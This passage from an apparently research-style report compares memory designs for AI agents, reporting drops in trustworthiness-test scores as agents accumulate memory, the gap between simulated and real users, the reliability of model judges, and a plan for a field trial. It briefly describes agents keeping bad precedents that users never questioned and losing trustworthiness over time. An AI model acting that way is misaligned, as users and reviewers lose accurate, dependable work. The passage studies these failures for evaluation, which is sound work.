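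The table shows the percentage of trustworthiness tests passed before and after the agent built up its memory.

| Model and tasks | ReasoningBank | TAME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, tool use | 75.8 → 58.1 | 76.2 → 72.8 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | 84.6 → 84.4 | 85.7 → 84.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, coding | 46.2 → 39.5 | 52.2 → 52.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, tool use | 77.5 → 76.2 | 81.2 → 79.5 |

The decline was large in some combinations and almost absent in others, so a builder can't assume that a design tested on one kind of work will be safe on another. TAME prevented most of both large declines. It also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on AIME competition mathematics to 73.3%, compared with 58.7% for ReasoningBank. On tool use, however, GPT-5.2 did better with no memory (48.6%) than with TAME (44.0%).

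It is unclear which part of TAME helps. Cheng and colleagues removed the warnings and the contribution estimates for science tasks, where trustworthiness fell by at most 1.6 points, but not for tool use or coding, where TAME's gains were largest. TAME also requires feedback on whether each task succeeded, which a bookkeeping assistant often won't get.

### Simulated users and model judges

Most of these results depend on models playing users, and simulated users are easier to work with than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users because they were more cooperative and gave more of the necessary information at the start. When an agent made a mistake, they also tended to change course quietly, whereas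 people objected. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The people were also playing assigned roles, so they may have behaved differently from customers with their own money at stake.

MemPABench's simulated users always accept or object when the assistant shows the behavior under test. Real users may give an assistant much less to learn from. The freelancer said nothing about receipts for seven months. This difference matters a great deal for bad precedents, which survive because users say nothing.

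Model judges add further uncertainty. In MemPABench, Gemini 3.8 Flash both played the users and graded the replies. Claude Sonnet 5 regraded 418 of them, and its scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.76, which is decent agreement, but individual grades could still be wrong. Xie and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.2, against only 50 hand-labeled responses, and it agreed with the labels on about 96%. A paired test can avoid much of this uncertainty because ordinary software can check which category the assistant used or whether it asked for a receipt.

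People should still read a sample of the failures, because the same wrong answer can need different repairs. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) examined 25 bad recommendations by hand. Sixteen came from outdated memories that the agent had failed to forget, and seven came from retrieving only some of the user's preferences. Better search would help with the incomplete retrievals but could make the failures from outdated memories worse.

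### What a field trial should record

A field trial would give the memory designs to different groups of real users at random and follow them for long enough that mistakes come to light. For a bookkeeping assistant, that means at least until an accountant has reviewed the year's books. With the users' consent, the trial should record:

- each stored decision, who made it, its reason, and every later use
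- each event that might justify a change, and whether the agent kept the practice, dropped it or asked
- each question, the answer, and whether the answer changed anything
- each correction by the user, how long the error had lasted, and what it cost to fix
- each repaired precedent that came back

Complaints alone would miss most of the precedents that an agent wrongly keeps. Testers should pick decisions at random, including ones that nobody questioned, and review them with the user and an accountant. The reviewers should not know which memory design the agent was using. They should also look at practices that the agent dropped, since a user may not notice when a good one disappears.

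The survey Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave their participants has useful questions for the end of the trial, such as whether the agent asked too much, how hard its questions were to answer, and whether the person would use it again. A design that produces few errors could still do poorly on these questions.

The trial would have to be fairly large because valid reasons for change are rare. If each user has two a year, collecting 100 for each of three designs requires 150 users for a year. A paired test can produce the same number in days, so a builder should use it to discard weak designs before the trial.
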